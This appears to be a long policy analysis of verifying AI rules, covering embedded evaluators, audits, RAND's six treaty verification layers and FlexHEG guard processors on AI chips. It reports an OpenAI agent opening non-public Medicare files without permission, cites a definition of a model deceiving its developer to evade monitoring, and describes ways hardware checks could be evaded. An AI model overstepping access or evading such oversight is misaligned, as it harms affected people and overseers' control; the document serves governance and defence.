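On 12 September 2026, Anthropic unilaterally committed to hosting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the commitment in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and proposed that other AI companies do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator has an advantage over an annual auditor because the evaluator is there when something happens. Unlike American bank supervisors, however, embedded evaluators have no legal backing, so a company can withdraw its invitation. The value of the pledges will therefore depend on the contracts. An evaluator who can read raw logs and incident reports will learn far more than one who attends meetings, and outsiders will benefit only if the evaluator is free to disclose what the company would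 prefer to keep private.

### Room for hardware evidence

In AB 1405, "attestation" refers to the standards that American accountants follow when they report on somebody else's claims, and has nothing to do with chips. Of these arrangements, the Illinois and European rules come closest to involving hardware, because they use training compute to decide which companies they cover. In both cases, the developer is the one who knows the figure.

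An Illinois developer that concealed a training run could appear to be below the 10²⁶ threshold and escape the audit. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state. The Act requires the statement to list the company's names, office addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its data centres or chips. The Act also lets the emergency management agency prescribe further information, so the agency could probably ask for a list of data centres without a new law.

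Auditors could also seek signed reports from a developer's servers, if the servers can produce them. An Illinois auditor could argue that the reports are among the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. A Californian auditor could ask for them and record it if the company didn't provide them. European inspectors can ask for access by technical means beyond a programming interface, which might include signed reports. The easiest use of the reports would be to compare the hashes of the audited model and the public one, since this involves only machines that the company has already declared.

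### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser) opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this about two months later, in August, and told the government about a month after that, in September. The Accord, the Illinois Act and the evaluators' pledges all came after June, but the incident is still useful for considering what such checks would have revealed if they had already been running.

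Ordinary attestation would have revealed nothing, because an agent can open the wrong file without changing the server's software or model. The signed report from that day in June could have looked the same as the previous day's.

A more ambitious system could have done better. The server could have run an approved program that recorded every request the agent sent to the internet, and the chip could have signed a hash of that record. The evidence would then have existed in June, but somebody would still have had to notice it. A list of permitted websites might not have helped, since a government portal can hold public pages and private files at the same address, and the people who run the portal know best which files are private. The signed record would have been most valuable in August, when investigators could have used it to see which files the agent requested and on what date, without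 having to trust a log that OpenAI could edit.

Attestation might also have given a warning before the event. A signed report of the network settings could have shown that the agent had internet access, but this would have indicated a problem only if OpenAI had meant the agent to work without it.

The findings of an annual audit would have depended on its date. An auditor who visited in May would have been too early to find the incident, and by the following May the government had known about it for months. In July the managers themselves did not know about it, so no document or interview would have revealed it, and the auditor could have found it only by sampling the agents' raw logs. If this session's log had been one of a million, an auditor who read 10,000 chosen at random would have had a 1% chance of picking it.

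An auditor could more realistically have found the weakness that let the incident go unnoticed. For example, the auditor could run a drill by setting up a dummy portal, having an agent enter it without permission, and timing how long the company takes to react. If staff had missed the intrusion for weeks, the auditor could have reported this before June. The third layer of the Accord would cover such a drill, since the external auditor has to assess whether monitoring and detection work. The Illinois auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, but the Act is about catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that opening health insurance files is far less serious than that.

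A duty to report could have shortened only the second delay, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. Illinois will give developers 72 hours from the time they learn enough to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. Applied to this case, that would have meant a report in August, within three days, instead of in September. But the incident probably wouldn't count. The Act's definition covers four things:

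- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Opening files fits none of these unless the agent also deceived OpenAI, and even then someone would have to show the link to catastrophe. The report would also have gone to officials in Illinois. The Act lets them pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments. The European definition of a serious incident fits the case no better. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure,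 breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Bringing Australian health files under the third of these would be a strained reading. The Accord doesn't require reports to any government, although its first layer targets exactly this kind of behaviour.

An embedded evaluator with access to incident reports could have known about the incident in August, on the same day as OpenAI's staff. Australia would have heard sooner only if the evaluator's contract allowed it to notify the Australian government.

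A reporting duty that fitted this case would require the developer to tell the owner whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone can prove harm. The deadline would still run from the moment the company finds out, which gives a careless company more time than a watchful one and perhaps a reason not to look very hard. Regulators could reduce that advantage by having auditors run regular drills and publish how long the company took to notice.

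## Six separate ways to check a rule between states

The audit rules in Illinois and the European Union assume that the government wants to catch a company that breaks them. Under a treaty, the government itself may cheat. It could order a developer to hide a training run, forbid the staff to mention it, and help deceive foreign inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines how one state could check another under these conditions. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and concludes that states could eventually build six largely independent verification layers. Each layer is a set of similar checks that, if complete, could verify a rule without the other five.

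The proposal covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. A much lower threshold would force inspectors to monitor consumer hardware, because 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 NVIDIA H100 chips.

### Four things to establish

Suppose two states adopt a rule that Baker and colleagues use as an example. Developers must test powerful models for how much they would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and may not deploy a model widely until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. Each state, as prover, declares its large AI data centres and what it used them for, including the models, data and code. It submits the sensitive parts through sealed hardware or a jointly guarded computer, so that the other state, as verifier, can test them without copying them. The verifier then has four subgoals:

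1. Confirm that the prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims. Otherwise it could submit a harmless model for testing and give the public a different one.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. Here, the verifier runs the weapons test or checks its result. This catches a state that declares everything honestly and hopes nobody notices that a model has no approval.
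3. Confirm that the prover has accounted for all large-scale use of its known data centres. Otherwise it could leave a third of the chips out of its declaration and run an untested model on them.
4. Confirm that the prover has no hidden data centres where it could deploy the model in secret.

If all four hold, the prover cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. It might still combine small violations, for instance by running half of a forbidden deployment on unaccounted-for chips in a known data centre and the other half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by halving the threshold for each subgoal.

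The scheme adapts one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Some rules need only part of the scheme. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state owns, the verifier only has to look for hidden data centres, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing. If a state has promised other countries access to a particular model, the verifier only has to confirm that the answers those countries receive come from that model.

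A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat the checks on only one subgoal, so it will choose the one with the weakest checks. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three subgoals but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A state that wanted to deploy an untested model would build a hidden data centre, and the verifier would catch it about 30% of the time, even if the 90% were raised to 99%.

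### The six layers

The table summarises the assessment that Baker and colleagues made in 2025.

| Layer | What it could show | What it relies on | How ready it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip features | Which code, data and models the chips used | Chips that the prover can't secretly alter, and a trustworthy design and factory | Basic versions on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
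| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have inspected, and readable traffic | Not ready; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use and similar readings fit the declared work | Tamper-evident meters, and trusted chips to re-run samples of the work | Not ready; several unsolved problems |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that an employee knows about and reports | Private contact with the verifier, and accomplices who are numerous or disloyal | Usable soon, with unclear effectiveness |
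| Interviews | Any breach that staff give away by accident | Access to the right people, and their difficulty in lying well | Usable soon, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any breach that spies, intercepted messages or hacked computers reveal | The skill of the verifier's own agencies | Already in use, with unclear effectiveness |

The chip layer would offer the most detailed evidence, but it is the hardest to secure. The same chips do the work and report on it, so repairing a serious flaw could mean replacing them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so states could build them for security alone and add them to existing data centres.

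The chip layer also needs outside help to deal with hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues imagine chips that block forbidden work wherever they are. Somebody would first have to find every factory that makes AI chips, and perhaps the older chips that lack this lock, probably using satellites and human sources.

They list 15 weaker methods as supplements, including satellite images, financial audits and cameras. A state could evade any of these, but the attempt might expose it. For example, an underwater data centre would be invisible to satellites, but only a few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

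### Whistleblowers and their own government

Large AI projects involve many people. The published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many other potential witnesses to a hidden data centre, such as builders, guards, power suppliers and the clerks who handled the payments.

The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many insiders know about it. If each insider independently had a 2% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a breach known to 50 people would be reported about 64% of the time, and one known to ten people about 18% of the time. A state would therefore keep the group small and loyal. It might also frighten everyone with a single threat, and then their decisions would not be independent.

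A government could also block or alter a whistleblower's messages. Encrypted email is little help to someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose keyboard it is filming. Baker and colleagues therefore propose visits in person:

1. The verifier guards an office near the developer's own. The treaty obliges the state to send the relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they have anything to report.
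2. Every visit lasts equally long, so that its length does not reveal who talked.
3. The employee sits at a computer containing the developer's declarations about that employee's work. A representative of each side supervises the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
4. The employee tells the verifier whether the declarations are true, within limits that both sides have agreed in order to protect trade secrets.

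An employee can expose a false declaration in an interview without knowing about the breach. If an engineer spent March training a language model, she would notice a declaration that her chips were forecasting the weather then. The state might send impostors, so the verifier would check interviewees' identities against publications and social media and test whether they know what their jobs require. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to choose whom to interview.

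*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best evidence on why whistleblowers come forward. At least 87% of those studied acted at least partly for moral reasons, and money was a factor in 27% of cases. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and four of the 30 received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, a ban on retaliation, witness protection, US visas for foreign informants, and rewards of perhaps 10–30% of any penalty, the share the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays.

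These findings apply poorly to a state that orders its own companies to cheat. Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, all of whom had succeeded in reporting what they knew, and 73% of the cases were American. An engineer who reported cheating in a country without a free press or independent courts would take a much greater risk. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but that may be too slow when a forbidden training run takes only a few months.

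A ban on retaliation gives whistleblowers little protection if the government that should enforce it ordered the breach. Baker and colleagues therefore mention asylum, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, would extend it to the whistleblower's family. This is important because a government can punish relatives who stay behind. But asylum only helps people who can leave, and a family that suddenly tries to leave may attract attention.

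*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that rewards for reporting a breach might look like paying citizens to betray their country. A reward set as a share of the penalty may also be worth nothing, since a breach of a treaty need not lead to a fine. The parties would probably have to create a fund in advance and, as Baker and colleagues suggest for any reward, pay only when other evidence confirms the report.

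### Interviews

An interview can reveal a breach that nobody intended to report, because people who have agreed on a lie may struggle to tell it consistently. The verifier could ask ten engineers separately what their chips were used for in March, then compare their answers with each other and with the declaration. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they inspect.

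Both sides would agree on a narrow range of interview questions to protect secrets, though this also helps a dishonest state rehearse its staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That could protect the researcher from bullying by foreign inspectors, but the researcher could not use the interview to report a breach privately with a government official listening.

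Scher also proposes that several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. A manager who wanted to hide a project would then have to find several people willing to sign a false statement, or keep the project secret from all of them.

Scher disagrees with Baker and colleagues about whether to develop better lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. Scher would sponsor research into better methods, and thinks even a weak signal could show where to investigate further. Baker and colleagues advise against developing such methods because they could be abused. Their caution seems right, since a government with a reliable lie detector could question every employee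 who came back from the verifier's office, and few people would dare to report anything.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews will become less useful if AI systems take over the work of engineers. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train the AI systems that do this engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but whoever removed it would become another possible witness.

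### National intelligence

Intelligence gathering does not need the prover's permission, so it is the only layer that could work without a treaty. Agencies can recruit human sources, intercept communications and break into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, to New START have protected some of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's technical monitoring.

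States with weaker intelligence agencies could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other breaking the rule. But each also has an interest in accusing the other falsely. An agency that wants to protect its sources may refuse to show its evidence, leaving other states to decide whether to believe the accusation.

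AI may make this work harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, says that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise and may make electronic communications less secure. It concludes that human sources will become more important. But it also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which may make human sources harder to run.

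Satellites can help agencies look for hidden data centres, but they don't reveal everything, even in an open country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps American data centres, says many sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported and could add up to a significant amount of computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 100-megawatt site could run more than 60,000 AI chips, so a much smaller site could still break the rule. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

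### How much protection the layers add together

When two layers check for the same breach, each may detect what the other misses. Suppose a state runs an untested model in a known data centre, and three layers each have a 60% chance of detecting it. The 60% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real chances.

- If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the breach is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. Together they catch it 93.6% of the time.
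- If one shared weakness disables all three a fifth of the time, they catch it 0.8 × 93.6% = 74.9% of the time.

Part of that drop is because each layer now catches only 48% of breaches overall. If each layer performed well enough when the weakness was absent to keep its average at 60%, the three together would catch about 79%.

Whether the layers share a weakness matters more than how many there are. Three more layers with the same weakness would raise the share of breaches caught from 75% to just under 80%, and no number of them could raise it above 80%. One more layer without the weakness would raise it to 90%, even if that layer caught only 60% of breaches by itself.

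Some of the layers share a supplier. The chip layer relies on the chip's designer to keep secret functions out of the hardware. The sensor layer depends on knowing how much computing a chip can do with a given amount of power, and a dishonest designer could understate this to leave room for undeclared work. Taps on the fastest links between NVIDIA's chips would have to fit into NVIDIA's own proprietary hardware. A government that controlled the designer could therefore weaken all three hardware layers. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart random samples of chips and comparing new chips with known ones, at considerable cost.

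Taps and sensors would also both be installed in buildings run by the prover's staff, and both may send their data to the same guarded computer for analysis. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines special hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. If one state secretly compromised that shared centre, it could distort the results from every device that relied on it. The hardware layers can also interfere with each other, because confidential computing may encrypt the traffic that taps need to read. The prover would then have to share keys with the guarded computer or switch the encryption off during normal operation.

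The three personnel layers all depend on people living under the same government. A small, carefully chosen group could keep a secret from whistleblower programmes, interviewers and foreign spies. Intercepted messages and hacked computers are somewhat independent, because they can expose people who never intended to talk. It would still be safer to plan as if there were two or three independent layers rather than six.

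The connections between layers can also help the verifier. A state that wants to defeat the hardware layers needs people who can find flaws, tamper with machines or alter a design, and any of them might reveal the attack. One specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

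### Doubtful evidence and abuse

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers independently raised suspicion about an honest state in 5% of inspections, about 26% of inspections would produce at least one false alarm. These figures are illustrative too, but they show why the parties need a procedure for doubtful cases.

Suppose a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work seems to require. The reason could be inefficient software or a secret model. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses, from mild to severe:

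1. Ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate that data centre more closely, with extra interviews and larger samples of its work.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows, ending with inspectors reading the prover's code.
4. Demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI data centres while the investigation continues.
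5. Impose a partial penalty, so that a state can't build up a serious breach from many doubtful ones.

A pause could cost an honest state a great deal of money, which would tempt a rival to invent suspicions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the parties agreeing beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. That would limit arguments over penalties, but the parties could still disagree about whether the evidence showed a breach.

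Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation or concentrate power. They would exempt small users of computing and limit how much information can leave the equipment that analyses declarations. Both sides would use the same simple, openly published designs for taps and sensors, and would dismantle random samples to look for hidden functions. If chips had a mechanism to prevent forbidden work, several parties would have to approve any decision to block a chip. Alternatively, the prover could control the licences for its own chips while the verifier watched each licence being issued. The verifier would then know which chips were in use but could not use the licences to shut down a rival's economy.

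### Limits and later criticism

RAND released the working paper without formal peer review. Baker and colleagues say they found plausible ways to meet every challenge they identified, but that a determined state could probably get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also leave open which organisations should do the checking and whether a given test measures danger.

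Covering only large-scale computing leaves another gap, because a dangerous model may not need many users to do harm. A state could give an untested model to a single military laboratory and stay below the threshold. The gap will widen as chips improve and algorithms need less computing. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to provide time to build defences against the newest models, but not to indefinitely prevent particular abilities from spreading.

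Scher's paper cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Hidden research on them would not undermine a rule about wide deployment, but a state could obey that rule while secretly developing methods that let it train a powerful model on fewer chips.

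Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that the United States and its allies would keep an AI agreement because their legal systems generally enforce treaties, while China would sign one intending to cheat. Their claim about China's intentions is a judgement that reliable checks could test. But the layers available soonest would also be the ones that work least equally for both sides. An American engineer who reported a breach could go to the press or the courts, while a Chinese engineer who did the same might need asylum. China could therefore learn more about American compliance from whistleblower programmes and interviews than the United States could learn about China's. Until the hardware layers are ready, the United States would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence agencies, and would have reason to accept only rules whose breach those agencies could detect. IFP, an American think tank,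 recommends using the two governments' AI dialogue to start preparing verification measures.

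## A separate guard processor beside each AI chip

When an AI chip reports on its own work, a flaw in the chip can also corrupt the report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the reporting to a second, much simpler processor. The design, known as FlexHEG, puts this guard, called a "guarantee processor", in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The designers would publish the guard's complete design so that rival states could look for hidden functions. Chip makers are unlikely to allow that for a whole AI chip, because its design is a trade secret.

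The original concept came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), and ARIA commissioned the fuller study that followed in 2025.

### The guard and its enclosure

In the strongest version, the guard sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. It can read all of this traffic and block whatever its rules forbid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, the most promising place for outsiders to build a guard. Data centre operators can already swap this card for another manufacturer's, and modern cards contain programmable processors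 and encryption hardware. But a network card handles only the traffic that leaves the server. To learn what happens inside, it would have to read the AI chip's memory over a separate connection, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

The guard must also check that the chip did the calculations its software declared. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guard repeat a random sample of them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so a guard as powerful as one of these could recheck roughly one operation in 192. It would usually miss a single false declaration. But if the software made 1,000 and couldn't predict which ones the guard would check, the chance of the guard missing all of them would be about 0.5%.

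The enclosure protects the guard from the machine's owner. Its walls can contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the tamper sensors working when the power is off. When the sensors detect a break-in, they erase the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign reports that a verifier would accept. The enclosure can also destroy the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. The designers keep the circuit that does this separate from the guard so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

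A sealed box is hard to cool and repair in a data centre. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls have to let air or liquid through without leaving room for an attacker's tools. Chips also break. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. If each enclosure held many chips, the operator would need spares inside it or a supervised way to open it.

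The best commercial enclosures protect small cryptographic devices, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. Petrie and Aarne still expect a state could probably defeat them. Such enclosures would nevertheless be an improvement on today's sealed processors, which can be defeated with cheap equipment. The size of the improvement depends on the cost of breaking each box, which they say is hard to estimate.

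### Counting each operation once

A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If each chip kept one running total and added every total it received, it would count the same work repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guard keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed:

1. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B with the log "A: 2,000".
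2. Chip B performs 1,000 more operations, and its guard now has the log "A: 2,000, B: 1,000".
3. Chip B sends its result back to A with this log. For each chip, A's guard keeps whichever figure is higher, so its own entry stays at 2,000 and it adds B's 1,000.

The total is 3,000, which is correct. With single running totals, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and got 5,000. The logs are small enough to send with the data. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 28 megabytes, while the chips exchange gigabytes.

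The figure covers all the work that could have influenced the result, except work whose output never left the chip that produced it, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training text. The guards can use the log to sign a statement that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to produce, without revealing the exact number.

A developer might try to evade the count by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back disguised as fresh data. The guards record a hash of all incoming data so that an auditor can later confirm it came from a legitimate source. Alternatively, the rules can impose a waiting period before chips may use the data. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP and the wait three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would have to chain ten runs together and spend more than two years waiting. The guards could let in small amounts of data without an explanation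 if they kept a tally.

A developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and join them into one system afterwards. This is harder to stop, because the runs are not connected during training and the guards would have no link to detect. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting the limit lower to allow for this and requiring developers to report basic facts about each run. A regulator could then question a company that was training a dozen similar models at once.

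### Showing that something was not done

A developer can show that it didn't carry out a forbidden training run by accounting for all of its chips' capacity. Suppose that a data centre could have performed 10 × 10²⁵ operations in June. The guards' signed records show that 6 × 10²⁵ were used to answer users and 3 × 10²⁵ to train small models, and that the remaining capacity was idle. If the records are genuine, no large training run took place there in June. If they covered only 7 × 10²⁵ operations and showed no idle time, the developer would have to explain the missing 3 × 10²⁵.

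Auditors would do this compute accounting by hand at AAL-3, but the guards could do it instead and release only the conclusion. Someone who rents out chips for weather simulations could prove that none of the chips ran AI in June and still keep their customers' identities private.

The proof covers only the chips on the list, so Petrie and colleagues would want a register of powerful AI chips, with monitors in the factories that make them. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them in secret.

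### Many small blocks instead of one guard

Petrie has also proposed building the protection into the AI chip itself. Ansari describes this alternative as thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs to work. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip is used, and a valid licence tops it up.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. They would take up about the same share of the chip's area if they were packed as densely as the rest of the chip.

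An attacker who disabled one block would still face thousands more, whereas a single guard is a single point of failure. But the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no sealed boundary around them all. They also do a narrower job, because an allowance limits how much a chip can be used but doesn't record which model it trained or on what data. Since the blocks are part of the chip's design, nobody could add them to chips already in use, and outside experts would find them harder to inspect than a separate guard with a published design.

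Ansari also considers adapting the performance counters that H100s already contain. This would be the cheapest option but the weakest, because the counters were designed for finding faults and software can get at them. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and using enclosed guards where the stakes are higher. That seems a sensible division, although nobody has yet measured the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guard, which Ansari regards as an open question. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to its neighbours would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%, but those figures cover only the encryption.

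### Reporting and enforcing

FlexHEG hardware can report what a chip did, or it can block certain uses of the chip. A guard that only reports gives the owner a signed statement to show to a regulator or a rival state. The owner can refuse to show it, and the other side can draw its own conclusions from the refusal. A guard that enforces would halt a training run that reached a set limit, even if the owner wanted it to continue.

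Reporting and enforcement need different enclosures. For reporting, tampering only has to leave a trace, because an inspector who finds it can disregard the reports. A guard used for enforcement must disable the chip before an intruder can disable the guard, because a state that has openly abandoned an agreement won't care about leaving traces.

Enforcement has the advantage against those whom punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorists or a very powerful state. But a guard can enforce only rules whose violation it can detect. The same calculation may find a weakness in a computer network whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Many ideas of what makes a model "safe" are also too vague to write as a program.

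A middle course is for the owner to lock its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to undo the lock early. Two states could each lock some of their chips, check that the other had done the same, and then lock more.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on enforcement. If one side breaks a reporting agreement, the other can respond at once, because its own chips are unrestricted. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass its guards could gain a lead while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. This is a strong argument for starting with reporting, especially while the enclosures remain unproven.

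### Licences that several governments sign

A government can switch off a chip from a distance by not renewing its operating licence, a small signed file with an expiry date. The guard checks the signature and the date, and if no new licence arrives in time, it stops the chip or limits what it can do. The government can't rely on sending a message to stop instead, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. The licence can arrive by any route, including a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

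The rules inside the guard can expire in the same way, which forces owners to install new ones. At the factory, the manufacturer would load the guard with the public keys of the governments entitled to approve rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest this basic arrangement:

- Every approving government must sign a new set of rules.
- Each set lasts for a limited time, such as three months.
- A majority of the approvers can extend the current set if they can't agree on a new one.

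With five approvers, one government could therefore block a new rule by withholding its signature, but it couldn't stop the chips, because the other four could extend the old rules. If three refused to sign an extension, the chips would lock when the rules expired, so the number of signatures an extension needs determines how many governments must act together to threaten the others with a shutdown.

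| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals that stop the chips | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | One government secretly extends old rules for its own data centres |
| 3 | 3 | Three governments threaten the other two with a shutdown |
| 5 | 1 | Any government can shut down everyone's chips |

The last arrangement would be especially dangerous if one government had found a way around its own guards, because it could refuse to sign and stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running. A government could also publicly agree to a strict new rule and then secretly sign an extension of the old one. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each government's signing key inside a guarded device that numbers every signature, so that it can't issue two conflicting ones, but they leave the details to further research.

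The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, because these have the leverage to insist on a veto. Smaller states might share one vote. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but also makes it harder to respond to a new danger, since the government least worried about it can block any rule. Even after every approver has signed new rules, chip owners can keep using the old ones until they expire. An update can also change who approves later updates, so the first group of governments could admit a new member or shut one out.

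Licences would help with chips that a state says it has lost. If the governments could prove that none of them had licensed those chips, the other side would have some assurance that the chips weren't running. Proving that no licence was issued is harder than proving that one exists, and would again depend on devices that log every signature.

### Wider exports with less surveillance

Ammann and Dalrymple argue in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that governments now have to choose between letting AI spread without oversight and imposing oversight that invades privacy. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers had to take the seller's word for how far a car had travelled. Chips would be safer to sell abroad if they could prove how their owners had used them. The exporter could also supply models that run only on such chips,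 with safeguards in place and weights encrypted so that the buyer can't copy them. The buyer would get private use of a powerful model, and the exporting government would learn only that the buyer had followed the rules.

The argument is most convincing for a buyer who wants to run models and has little interest in taking the hardware apart. It is weaker for the buyers that American export controls mainly target, because they would have the chips in their own buildings and a state's resources to open them. The guard also could not identify who ultimately benefits from a calculation, so an exporter that needs to know who is behind a customer would still have to search company records.

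The guard would also reduce surveillance less than first hoped. Dalrymple originally wanted chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority needed to know who owned them or where they were. In the 2025 study, he and his colleagues conclude that early versions can't achieve this. Nobody could justify trusting a new enclosure that much, so inspectors would have to visit the chips, and they would need a register of owners and locations to find them. The guard could still keep the content of the work private, which is what many companies care about most.

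### The dispute over remote shutdown

A general operating licence for FlexHEG chips would amount to a kill switch, something the Chip Security Act would not require. Petrie and colleagues themselves call such a licence requirement "effectively a remote off-switch". A foreign hospital or bank that relied on these chips could lose its computing because of a dispute between governments, even if it had broken no rules.

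The designers offer three answers. The hardware can be set up to report and nothing else, so there is no licence to withhold. If licences are used, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. The guard could also fall back on a permanent set of basic rights when a licence expired. Small clusters could then still run anything, and larger ones could run models that the authorities had already approved as safe.

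These answers help, but they depend on who controls later updates. Petrie and colleagues would like to make some kinds of future rule impossible, such as one that forces chips to report to a government, but they doubt that early versions of the guard could do this. A compulsory update might therefore turn a guard sold only for reporting into an off-switch. For a wary buyer, the important safeguard is that updates are voluntary. Making the basic rights irrevocable also has a drawback, because nobody could then reliably fix a loophole in them.

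A related objection is that the system would give a few governments easy and precise control over AI everywhere. They could slow a type of chip that one country relies on, or force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie reply that each major state could veto such a rule, and that the guards would go only into specialised AI chips, not personal devices. The veto protects the states that hold it, but it does little for a country outside the group if those states agree on a rule that harms it.

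The designers also argue that states would adopt such a scheme only if they saw AI as roughly as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose some form of control anyway. That may be true, and it is a reason to compare FlexHEG with harsher controls, but people who don't expect those controls have no reason to accept the comparison.

Finally, the guard is a new target for attackers. A thief who stole the signing keys could authorise forbidden work, and a flaw shared by every guard might let a hostile state disable or subtly sabotage all of a rival's chips at once. A country that helped design the enclosure could leave a weakness that only it could exploit. Publishing the design and dismantling random samples would reduce these risks. Aarne and Petrie also suggest fitting two guards, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could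 then cheat through its own guard, but either could halt the other's chips by making its guard disagree. Using three guards and a majority vote would prevent a single bad guard from halting the chips.

### Prototypes and money

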